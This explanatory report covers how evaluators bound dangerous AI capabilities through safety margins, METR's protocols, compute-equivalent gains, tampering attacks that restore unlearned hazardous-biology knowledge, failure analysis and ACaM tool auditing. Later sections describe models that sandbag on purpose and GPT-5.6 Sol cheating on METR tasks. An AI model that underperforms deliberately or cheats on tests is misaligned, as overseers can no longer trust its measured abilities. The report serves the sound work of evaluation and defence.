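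Evaluators can't test a teacher model that nobody has built yet. They would also struggle to justify ruling out later fine-tuning on its answers, because they would have to rely on other companies to withhold answers that look harmless. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that closed providers could vet customers who want detailed scientific help, and that open developers could test for this kind of training while allowing for future improvements in closed models. They don't consider either measure a complete solution.

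It is uncertain how far the result extends, because a language model did the grading. It agreed with human experts on 88% of the comparisons they made, but caught only about half of the mistakes researchers had planted, and in chemistry one mistake can ruin a procedure. Closing 71% of the gap between two models' scores therefore doesn't necessarily close 71% of the gap in how useful they are to an attacker.

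OpenAI's cyber experiment also provides contrary evidence, since training gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful runs did not improve its performance. Perhaps long hacking runs are harder to learn from than written answers, or gpt-oss had less room to improve because OpenAI had already trained it with much the same methods as its closed models. The effect of such training may be large for written scientific advice and small for agents.

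### Tests of open-weight models released in 2026

Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". Few developers seem to have run such tests, at least in public.

Z.AI, which co-wrote that framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The framework presents this as a good example but does not mention anyone fine-tuning the model to make it more dangerous. Releasing the model in stages gave Z.AI time to change its mind, but once the weights were out, an attacker could do as much with them as after an immediate release.

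Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 10 August 2026. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks among the areas it covers. There is no known published test of an adversarially fine-tuned Muse Glimmer or GLM-5.3, though the developers or their partners may have run one privately.

Outside researchers have not filled the gap. TamperBench and Kaunismaa and colleagues both used older models, and TamperBench, which covers Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, measures compliance. The gpt-oss study remains the most thorough public example, but the company that ran it had an unusually good training stack, help from SecureBio and METR, and a model it had built itself. A smaller developer may not be able to repeat the study. Independent researchers can try once the weights are public, but by then a bad result can no longer stop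 the release.

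## Turning a measured score into a bound: margins, forecasts and harsher tests

A developer can add a margin to the score it measured to allow for improvements it can't test yet, such as those from fine-tuning on the answers of a future model. The margin can also allow for scaffolds nobody has written and combinations nobody has tried.

Write m for the best score the evaluators measured, d for the margin and θ for the threshold. They declare the model below the threshold if

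m + d < θ.

Let G be the elicitation gap, so that the best score anyone could reach is m + G. If d is at least G, then m + G ≤ m + d < θ, and the declaration is correct. If d is smaller than G, the declaration may be wrong. Suppose m is 50, d is 12 and θ is 70. Then m + d is 62, so the model passes. If G is 25, the model could reach 75 and the declaration is false. If G is 15, the model could reach 65 and the declaration is true, but only by luck, since the margin didn't cover the gap. The evaluators can't tell these two cases apart, because m, d and θ are the same in both.

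Setting a margin therefore means putting an upper limit on a gap that nobody has measured. Evaluators can estimate that limit from how much earlier modifications raised scores, or they can run a test harsher than anything they expect from attackers and use the resulting score as the bound.

Evaluators should allow separately for sampling error by starting from the top of the confidence interval, so if the 95% interval around m runs from 46 to 54, the cautious starting point is 54. METR (2024), in an example protocol for evaluating autonomous AI systems, tells evaluators to repeat all the tasks until the interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early, or else to treat the model as above the threshold. METR sees little benefit in demanding 99% confidence, because most of the doubt is about whether the threshold is in the right place.

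### How METR's protocol sets a margin

The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 holds tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and each level above it covers times four times as long, up to level 6 with tasks of 64 to 256 hours. Evaluators average the model's success rates within each level and add the seven averages to get a sum S. They then convert S into a time horizon in hours:

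H = 4^S / 60

One of METR's example models has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the five easiest levels and zero on the other two. These rates add up to an S of 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

The developer then adjusts this score for whatever might improve the model and compares the result with a threshold. The right adjustment depends on what the developer plans to do. If it wants to publish the weights, the adjustment has to cover fine-tuning by anyone who downloads them. If it wants to train a larger version, the adjustment has to cover the larger model, because somebody could steal its weights.

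Adding a margin of x to S multiplies the horizon H by 4^x. If the threshold is 8 hours, the example model reaches it when S rises by about 1.1. METR's scaffold work on GPT-4, which added 8 points, gives a rough idea of whether that is likely. If similar work added 8 points at every level with room for it, S would rise by 0.46 and the horizon would rise to about 3.2 hours. A gain of 16 points, about the most that METR's margin of error allows, would raise the horizon to about 5.6 hours. Both horizons are below the threshold, so the model passes in either case.

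That calculation depends on the assumption that the gain carries over. METR measured the gain on a different set of tasks and says it supports only "very approximate estimates" of performance after more elicitation. A less even improvement could also raise the horizon more. The first model succeeds on 50% of tasks that take a few hours and 10% of those that take a day. Another of METR's example models succeeds on 85% and 70%, and its horizon is 8.2 hours, so an attacker who raised the first model's success rates to those levels would cross the threshold.

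METR had no general rule it felt able to defend for turning scores into safeguards, and offered only what it called a very conservative starting point. If the measured horizon is below 1 hour, it considered a risk of catastrophe above 0.1% unlikely, even if the developer later scaled the model up by as much as four times. That leaves a lot of room for untested improvements, but it no longer helps with leading models, whose horizon AISI put at about 14 hours on its cyber tasks, at a stricter success rate than METR usually uses.

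METR also argues that a margin might be large enough if a developer's own team can't get much more out of a model in a month. It considers this "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But METR cautions that the team may have been unlucky and missed a simple trick, or that general progress with agents may make the improvement much easier later.

Evaluators can at least detect the second weakness. METR wants them to measure how well agents perform in the future and compare the results with their earlier projections. If a report allowed for 10 points of improvement and the model has gained 14 by the next test, the next margin should be larger. But this correction comes too late if the developer has already published the model's weights.

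### Measuring gains in training compute

Gains on different tests are hard to compare. Five points on a maths test may mean a bigger improvement than ten on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted each gain into the training compute that would have produced it. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain, and it works as follows:

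1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the higher score.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much, on that test, as five times the training compute.

Davidson and colleagues searched published papers for a small model that beat a bigger one once it had the enhancement, and ran no experiments themselves. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and access to a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute.

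The table shows some of their estimates, which come from models of the GPT-3 and early GPT-4 period and are now history.

| Enhancement | Gain where it helped most | Gain elsewhere | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, maths and dates | None on translation | About 0.1% of training compute |
| Retrieval of similar text | 43 on one set of texts | Almost none on two others | Under 3.3% of training compute |
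| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 67 on a letter puzzle | Smaller on many tests | Up to 10 times the compute per answer |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | At least 10 on a coding test | Too little data for a firm estimate | About 80 times the compute per answer |
| Training to follow instructions | More than 3,900 on following instructions | None on many language tests | About 0.3% of training compute |

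"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the enhancements it surveyed improved benchmark performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A margin added to a measured score would therefore have had to be large even to cover attackers with little money.

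The largest estimated gains are the least reliable. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method performs well. A gain can also look large because extra training barely helps on a test, so matching even a modest improvement takes an enormous C′. And when a bare model can't do a task at all, such as one that requires running code, C′ has no sensible value. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates together show the typical size of a gain.

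They therefore suggest that developers use a safety buffer, which works like a lowered threshold.

### When a 5-fold and a 4-fold gain make 20

Suppose a browser improves a model as much as a 5-fold increase in training compute would, and a better scaffold as much as a 4-fold increase. If the gains are independent, so that the scaffold is worth a factor of 4 with or without the browser, the two together are worth a factor of 20. But if the scaffold helps mainly by making the model look things up in a local manual, the browser may already provide most of that benefit, in which case the two together are worth little more than a factor of 5.

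The amount of overlap can determine whether the model's estimated score crosses the threshold. Suppose the measured score is 40, the threshold is 55, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points. With complete overlap, the gain is 5-fold, which adds 10.5 points and puts the model at 50.5, below the threshold. With no overlap, the gain is 20-fold, which adds 19.5 points and puts it at 59.5, above the threshold.

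Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, handle partial overlap by raising the smaller gain to a power, which they call composability. Nobody has measured that power in this example. If it is 0.3, the combined gain is 5 × 4^0.3, or about 7.6, and the model scores about 53. If it is 0.6, the combined gain is about 11.5 and the score is about 56, just over the threshold.

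A factor of 20 isn't a safe maximum either, because enhancements can make each other more effective. On Google's memory corruption tests, tools and repeated attempts together added far more than the sum of their separate gains. Davidson and colleagues suspect that each further enhancement on the same task usually adds less, but they found few studies that reported results for enhancements both separately and in combination.

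Lifland and colleagues were surprised to estimate a larger gain from combining the LATS scaffold with the older ReAct loop than from LATS alone, since they had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant. On a set of questions that need facts from several documents, they estimated a gain of 4 from ReAct, 400 from LATS and about 1,850 from both, slightly more than the product of the two separate gains (1,600). The evidence is weak, since they extrapolated all three figures from a 15-point difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

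### A forecast of future gains

Lifland and colleagues did this work in 2024 for SaferAI, which assesses the risks of AI models. They wanted to know how much more capable a published or stolen model would become as people kept inventing enhancements for it.

They took the estimates of Davidson and colleagues, added several more, and adjusted each by hand to represent an "average task". They grouped the enhancements into five categories: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and training data. Then they combined the total gains of the categories, with the largest first:

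total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

M is another guess about overlap. It is set at 0.6, so each further category counts for less. In the fitted trend, each year's new enhancements were worth a tenfold increase in training compute.

The result depends heavily on M. With M at 0.3, the trend falls to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, or about fourfold. With M at 0.8, it rises to 1.6, or about fortyfold. The totals vary even more. By late 2023, the five categories had reached gains of 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. The formula combines these into a total gain of about 1,200 with M at 0.3, about 45,000 at 0.6 and about 2.4 million at 0.8. Simply multiplying the five gains together would give over 800 million, which is implausible.

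Such a trend would let a developer work out how fast a margin has to grow. If each tenfold gain adds 15 points, as in the example above, the three trends give these margins:

| Trend | Six months until the next test | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| About fourfold a year | 4.5 points | 18 points |
| Tenfold a year | 7.5 | 30 |
| About fortyfold a year | 12 | 48 |

A 12-point margin might be enough, even under the steepest trend, for a developer that keeps its weights secure and tests again in six months. For an open-weight model, the margin would have to remain sufficient for as long as anyone uses the model.

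Gains can't continue at the same rate forever on a fixed model. For example, Lifland and colleagues think it practically impossible for any enhancement to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. But they had no data on where the limit lies.

They ask readers not to take their number too seriously, because many of its inputs were guesses and they consider the "average task" poorly defined. Their trend also reflects heavier spending as well as better methods, since newer enhancements often use more compute. For long forecasts, they recommend mostly dropping compute-equivalent gains and instead tracking raw scores in experiments that keep the model fixed and add enhancements in different combinations. For dangerous abilities, they want those experiments to use tests of the relevant ability.

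This is good advice for anyone setting a margin. A trend in raw scores on hacking tasks is direct evidence about next year's hacking scores, whereas turning a compute-equivalent gain averaged over maths, coding and quizzes into a forecast of those scores takes several guesses.

### Margins in company frameworks

Anthropic built a margin into its first policy in 2023. According to Davidson and colleagues, the policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered the evaluation threshold met if the model passed at least half the tasks. A model that solved half the tasks 10% of the time and never solved the rest would meet the threshold with an average success rate of 5%.

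This covers modifications that make a model more reliable, since a task it solves one time in ten already counts in full, but it works much less well for modifications that give the model new abilities. A model that scored zero on eleven of the twenty tasks would pass as safe, even if a browser would let it solve all eleven.

By 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If a model had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards and do a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger ones. The phrase "sufficiently far away" doesn't specify the size of the margin, so how strict the requirement is depends on who judges the distance.

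A margin matters most when the rules attach a serious consequence to crossing the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. To keep such a promise, a developer has to know that a model is near a threshold before it gets there.

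Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, partly to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, sets rules for the timing, publication, redaction and external review of Risk Reports. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has had the authority to request an external review. An outside reviewer could ask about the size of the margin and the evidence for it, which readers of a redacted report may be unable to judge.

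The size of the margin depends as much on how often a developer retests as on any rule about thresholds. In its protocol, METR considers testing after every doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Each round could take up to a month and cost up to $2 million, so ten rounds a year could cost up to $20 million. METR thinks spending much more than that might become a significant expense for the smallest frontier developers. A developer that tests less often saves money but needs a larger margin, and may then have to treat harmless models as dangerous.

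### A harsher test in place of a margin

Engineers design buildings to hold several times the load they expect, and *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) applies the same idea to language models. Evaluators can't try every prompt, but they can alter the model itself, which should bring out more capability than a prompt would. If the altered model stays below the threshold, prompts probably can't push the original above it.

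Such tampering directly tests what attackers can do with an open-weight model, as in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss. Outsiders can't alter the weights of a model that stays on the developer's servers, so in that case the tampered model's score only estimates a limit on what their prompts could achieve.

Che and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and used eight methods of "unlearning" to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model for each method and added one that other researchers had published, which made 65 models. They then tried eleven attacks on each:

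- Five attacks changed only the prompt. Most of them used an automated search for text that would bring the knowledge back.
- Two attacks altered activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it reads and writes.
- Four attacks altered the weights, by removing some of them or by fine-tuning the model on harmless text or on biology papers.

Che and colleagues designed each attack to work for any question, so that it would bring out knowledge and not just force a particular answer. The table shows the accuracy of some of the models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing would score about 0.25.

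| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, nothing suppressed | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Erasure of Language Memory seemed to remove the knowledge completely. Prompts recovered only a little of it, but tampering with the model recovered all of it. An evaluator who relied on prompts would have needed a margin of 33 points to cover the knowledge still in the weights.

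The tampering also took little training. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and a single step was enough to raise the score by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only Tamper Attack Resistance held up well, but it had damaged the model so badly that it often had trouble producing fluent text.

To test whether fine-tuning attacks could give an upper bound on the success of prompt attacks, Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best of five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models (98%). It also did at least as well on 60 models (92%) when compared with a prompt attack that the UK's AI Security Institute had kept secret from the researchers who worked on the defences. On the other five, the institute's attack scored higher, so the fine-tuning score would have been too low to serve as an upper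 bound.

Even if the 65 models were independent and fine-tuning fell short on only one, the true failure rate could be as high as about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence. But the models are far from independent, as Che and colleagues acknowledge. All 65 come from the same small model, and most are snapshots from the same eight training runs, so the result is closer to eight observations of one model than to 65 separate confirmations.

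The original Llama, which is in the table but is not one of the 65, is an exception. The best prompt attack on it reached 0.75, and the best tampering reached only 0.71. The pattern may hold mainly when somebody has hidden knowledge that a model has, since a little fine-tuning is very good at uncovering it.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models show that the stand-in could fail badly. Those models learned the hazardous biology only slowly, so a brief fine-tuning attack would have suggested a low limit. They would have exceeded that limit when given an ordinary prompt containing the right abstract. Larger models also tend to make better use of long prompts and tools, which the biology experiment with Llama didn't test.

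The pattern is a good reason to include tampering in an evaluation, but it does not prove that tampering gives an upper bound. A given round of fine-tuning is not guaranteed to bring out more capability than every possible prompt.

Tampering can also improve predictions. When Che and colleagues used a few known attacks to predict the success of the best prompt attack, including tampering raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. Fine-tuning on harmless text and removing some weights tracked the institute's secret attack better than stronger tampering did. An evaluator who wants a forecast may therefore choose a milder attack than one who wants a cautious limit.

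The cautious limit can be too strict for closed models. If prompts can reach only 0.38 and the evaluators use 0.71, they may restrict a model that outsiders couldn't misuse. That is probably acceptable when failing to restrict a dangerous model would be catastrophic, but a developer under commercial pressure will be tempted to dismiss the harsher score as unrealistic.

### Where margins fail

A margin has to be added to a measured score, and a test with too few hard tasks can't produce a reliable one for a strong model. When METR released its task suite in 2024, it considered it "fairly unlikely that this task suite will saturate prematurely". In May 2026, METR said that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Adding a margin to such a measurement doesn't help, because the model's real horizon might be 20 hours or 200.

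The 2024 protocol already had this weakness at its two hardest levels, which contained only one or two tasks. If a level contains a single task, a model that learns to solve it gains a full point in S, and its horizon quadruples. A bug in that task or a leaked solution could have the same effect.

A ceiling also hides the elicitation gap. Suppose a model scores 95% with a basic scaffold and 97% with a better one. The measured gain is two points, but the better scaffold might add 30 points on harder tasks. A margin based on the easier test would then be far too small.

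A margin based on past gains can also fail when methods improve suddenly, because it assumes that future gains will be about as large. METR concedes that a new technique might improve a model's reasoning across the board even if nothing in the model's earlier failures hinted at it. Even ordinary software settings can raise a score by more than a margin based on METR's 8-point scaffold gain would allow. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by 25 points.

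An average margin can be wrong for the task that matters. Toolformer's tools multiplied scores by more than 20 on some tests but did not improve translation. If a modification adds 40 points on one dangerous task and nothing on four others, the average gain is 8 points, and a margin of 8 is 32 points too small for the dangerous task. METR's suite measures general ability at computer work, and METR warns that the suite would not detect a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but poor with computers.

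The horizon score can hide the same problem. Success rates for one of METR's example models decline slowly, from 100% on the easiest level to 20% on tasks that take a person about a month, yet its horizon is only 2.8 hours. METR says evaluators should treat such a profile as a red flag and assume that the overall score is misleading. Adding a margin of a few hours to the horizon would not account for a 20% chance of completing a month-long task, such as METR's example of breaking into a network and turning it into a botnet.

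When a model comes close to a threshold, METR often prefers pausing to develop better tests over taking expensive precautions against a danger that may not exist. This makes sense when the margin is mostly guesswork. But METR warns that developers may then face intense pressure to build tests that give the result they want, and it asks that independent experts examine the new tests and their results.

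## How to find out what an evaluation left out

Evaluators who know why a model scored low can often fix the cause and then need a smaller margin. They can look for causes by reading failed runs, hiding an ability in a model and trying to recover it, analysing the code of the model's tools, or having someone check the result later.

### Reading failed runs

A run's transcript records what the model wrote, which commands it issued and what its tools returned. In its elicitation guidelines, METR asks evaluators to read the transcript of every test run that fell short of the best possible score and write down why. The evaluators then sort the failures into three categories by how easy they are to fix.

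| Category | Meaning | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix removes it on nearly any task | The agent waits for a human to approve its plan | Fix it or patch over it | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | No obvious fix exists | The agent misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try in good faith to fix it | Normally count it as a failure |
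| Tradeoff | A fix for this task may do harm on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix the most important types, or choose to patch over them | Count it as a failure, unless the evaluators chose to patch that type |

Evaluators normally don't use the test tasks for development, to avoid overfitting. They may still fix spurious failures on those tasks, because a fix that works on nearly any task isn't tailored to one. Development can stop once the evaluators have dealt with all the spurious failures and every major type of other failure. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the five biggest causes of these other failures is enough.

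METR gives three signs that failures caused by a model's habits are spurious: an attentive person without expertise could spot and correct them, GPT-4 could learn to recognise them, and they mostly go in the same direction. A model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are has a bad habit that a line in the prompt might fix. If it sometimes underestimates difficulty and sometimes overestimates it, it probably has poor judgment, which is a real failure.

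In a hypothetical test run, an agent has to recover a deleted file from a copy of a disk and may use up to 2 million tokens. It looks up the disk format online, but its browser omits a table from the page, so it guesses the size of a storage block and uses that guess in a recovery script. It then writes that the user can run the script, submits after 300,000 tokens, and scores zero.

The final mistake is spurious, because there is no user and one sentence in the prompt would tell the agent that. The browser problem is a tradeoff, because special handling for one website wouldn't help with others. The guess is a real failure if it was possible to work out the block size from the disk copy and the agent didn't know how.

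If the evaluators attribute the failure to the final mistake, they may count the run as a success. They could also rewind to just before the submission and let the agent continue. It would then run its script, get gibberish, and either find the right block size or fail. Counting the run as a success is more cautious when estimating an upper bound on the agent's capability, but it may credit the agent with a skill it doesn't have.

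Sorting also gives evaluators a lot of discretion. Under METR's rule, they must not use this discretion to lower the total score, and METR treats a much lower score after exclusions or reruns as evidence of gaming. A third party can read the transcripts to check that each failed run has an explanation and belongs in a category that can count as a failure.

#### Whether the categories hold up

METR had not tested the categories when it published them. In 2024 it applied them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which it ran in a simple scaffold on 77 tasks. Human annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of these mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. Bad reasoning was the most common type of mistake, at 28%.

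METR then tried repairing ten failed runs in which the agent had jumped to a conclusion that its reasoning didn't support. It rewound each run to that point, sampled new actions until one avoided the mistake, and let the agent continue. Four of the ten runs succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent got stuck repeating itself.

This is only weak evidence for METR's view that some failures hide an ability the model has. METR chose a mistake it expected to be easy to fix, and with ten runs the true rescue rate could be from about 12% to 74%. METR also does not mention comparing the result with an ordinary second attempt from the same point, which might have rescued some of the runs too.

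The experiment does show that METR's options for handling spurious failures can produce different scores. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 runs, and 51% of its 60 failures are spurious, as they were for GPT-4o. Counting all the spurious failures as successes raises the score to about 71. If fixing their causes turns only four in ten of them into successes, the score rises to about 52. The agent would therefore exceed a threshold of 60 under the first method but not the second.

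Other researchers sort failures differently. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has a language model assign each failure to understanding, approach, execution or infrastructure. It puts "incomplete or abandoned" work under approach, although METR would often call giving up early spurious. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) uses fixed rules, with a manual review of a 20% sample. It counts a run as a reasoning failure if the agent stopped without claiming to be finished, which could cover both refusing the task and trying but getting stuck. Percentages from these schemes therefore can't show how much scores would rise with better elicitation.

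#### Broken tasks and false successes

Reading a model's runs can also reveal faults in the test. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it reviewed many failed runs by an earlier version and identified seven problematic tasks. Some relied on tools the agent lacked, and others had ambiguous instructions. Removing the seven tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The increase was well within the margin of error, and GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion. METR calls the procedure "highly biased" because it covered only failed runs, so it would have missed tasks that a model passed for a bad reason.

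Evaluators need to read successful runs too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used software to analyse agents' logs and checked a sample of the flagged runs by hand. Its researchers found the test examples in the official τ-bench scaffold this way, but only after they had finished evaluating the agent.

METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. Without cheating, the model might still have scored above 11.3 hours, because it might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on.

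Reading transcripts works best for problems that leave a trace, such as a refusal, a crash or a missing program. A transcript can't show how the model would have done after fine-tuning. It may also reveal little about the later parts of a task. *Failure as a Process* (2026) analysed 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. The median run had 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7. The steps after such an error are poor evidence of whether the agent could have finished the task if it had avoided the error. If a model fails on purpose, its transcript may look like that of a model that can't do the task.

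### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Evaluators usually can't tell how much of a model's ability they have failed to elicit, because they don't know how much it has. They can tell if they hide an ability in the model themselves, because they then know what there is to find.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. The natural measure of success is the share of the hidden performance they recovered. Suppose a locked model scores 20 without the password and 70 with it. Elicitation that raises the score to 60 without the password has recovered 80% of the hidden performance and missed 10 points.

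Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the rest.

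Poor demonstrations gave worse results. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, it did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own score with the password, however many examples they added. They point out that this weakens an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem gets worse if a model's hidden ability exceeds what any human can demonstrate.

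Without good demonstrations, the researchers could still grade the model's own answers and reinforce the correct ones. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability, but only if the locked model sometimes succeeded by itself. The method did worse on maths because the weak model that the locked model imitated was very bad at it, which left few correct answers to reinforce.

*The Elicitation Game*, published in 2025, tested ordinary password-locked models alongside models whose hidden ability was meant to be harder to recover. The second kind were trained with a method based on circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of certain text. Prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken models. The results also suggested that combining techniques helps, and the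 paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

An evaluator who tried only prompts on the multiple-choice version would have concluded that prompting was enough. A planted ability is therefore informative only if it resembles the ability that the safety claim is about, in both task format and subject.

#### Models that underperform on purpose

Planted abilities are also the main way to study sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes underperformance a developer builds in for an experiment from underperformance that comes from a model's own learned objectives. Experiments with locked models study the first kind, but evaluators of new models worry more about the second.

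In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those but couldn't do so reliably. Training the models on a single correct demonstration consistently brought out the full performance of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the others too, which led to false alarms.

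The false alarms matter less when evaluators want an upper bound on how capable a model could become, because they can use the higher score whether the ability was hidden or newly taught. They do have to tell the two apart when checking whether a model is sandbagging.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered hidden abilities without changing the weights. They compared a model's activations when it answered honestly and when it underperformed, and found a direction in which the two differed. They then set the activations along that direction to their honest value. On eleven locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions. A smaller shift toward the honest value often fails because performance stays low until the value passes a threshold.

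The method needs a few examples of the model behaving honestly. Researchers who locked the model can get these by using the password, but an evaluator with a real model may not know any prompt that makes it do its best. The direction also depends on how the model came to underperform, so one found by prompting a model to fail didn't undo a lock created by fine-tuning. The method did not work at all on the circuit-broken models.

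#### How planted abilities differ from natural ones

Greenblatt and colleagues give three reasons why real gaps may be harder to close than the ones they created with password locks. An ability might stay hidden for reasons that depend on context in more complicated ways than a password lock, which can be a simple rule inside the model. A real model might never produce the good behaviour by chance, so there would be nothing to reinforce. The researchers had also trained their models to do the hidden task well shortly before locking the skill, which may have made it unusually easy to recover.

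One experiment used very small models that were trained from the start to hide an ability unless it was unlocked. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned the lock later, though the total was still small. This is reassuring about how hard such locks are to remove, but it doesn't address abilities that nobody deliberately hid.

Experiments with locked models also don't measure what a browser or a better scaffold would add, because they cover only abilities that the right prompt could bring out. A team that recovers every planted ability has shown that it can overcome one kind of obstacle. Failure is more informative, because the team has missed an ability it knew was there.

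METR suggests running a whole evaluation on a password-locked model to check that the lock doesn't affect the final score, but doesn't make this a firm requirement. For real models, METR also relies on other evidence. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements independently, but they are still useful because the developer is more likely than anyone else to know about a better set-up.

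### Analysing the code of the tools

A report may name a tool but leave out much of what the tool can do. An agent's language model is normally given only a short description of each tool, and nothing ensures that the description matches the tool's code. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found mismatches in 10% to 13% of cases.

Their system, ACaM, reads the source code of a whole agent without running it and works out what the agent could access, send out or execute. It goes through these steps:

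1. It finds the agent's tools, its control loop and the channels through which data moves, such as files, shared variables and network connections.
2. It labels each channel public, internal or secret. A language model may raise a label but never lower it.
3. It traces through the code which data can reach which channel.
4. It asks a language model only what the structure of the code can't settle, such as whether a condition checks a user's privileges. The model can't overrule anything the code analysis has established.
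5. It passes the results from tool to tool until nothing changes.

In one example, a tool called get_news logs in to a news service with a secret token and keeps the token in memory that all the tools share. Another tool, sync_prefs, sends the contents of that memory to a server that stores the user's preferences. Each tool looks harmless when checked on its own, but together they send the token to a server that doesn't need it.

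ACaM assumes that the language model might call any tool in any order, which is the kind of over-approximation used in program analysis. A capability evaluation, by contrast, records only the calls the model made during the test.

Santra and colleagues collected 43 real agents. They annotated 10 originals and 14 variants by hand, having planted hidden leaks in the variants. ACaM's average score on these 24 agents was 98.3%, using a measure that penalises both missed capabilities and false alarms. It scored 93.4% without the language model, and language models alone scored 81.4% even with the best set-up for each agent. The language models usually identified where a secret came from and where it left, but they missed or garbled the route between in 40% of cases, compared with 7% for ACaM.

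In the 43 unmodified agents, ACaM found 123 paths by which an attacker could run code or obtain credentials. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 123 exist in the code, and they built working attacks for ten findings. ACaM also flagged about 1,800 less severe paths, but only another AI agent checked those.

The accuracy figure is probably somewhat too high, because ACaM's developers planted the leaks and annotated the answers themselves. Their hand annotation also left out the more complex properties that ACaM proposes for each agent, although several of the ten attacks depended on those properties.

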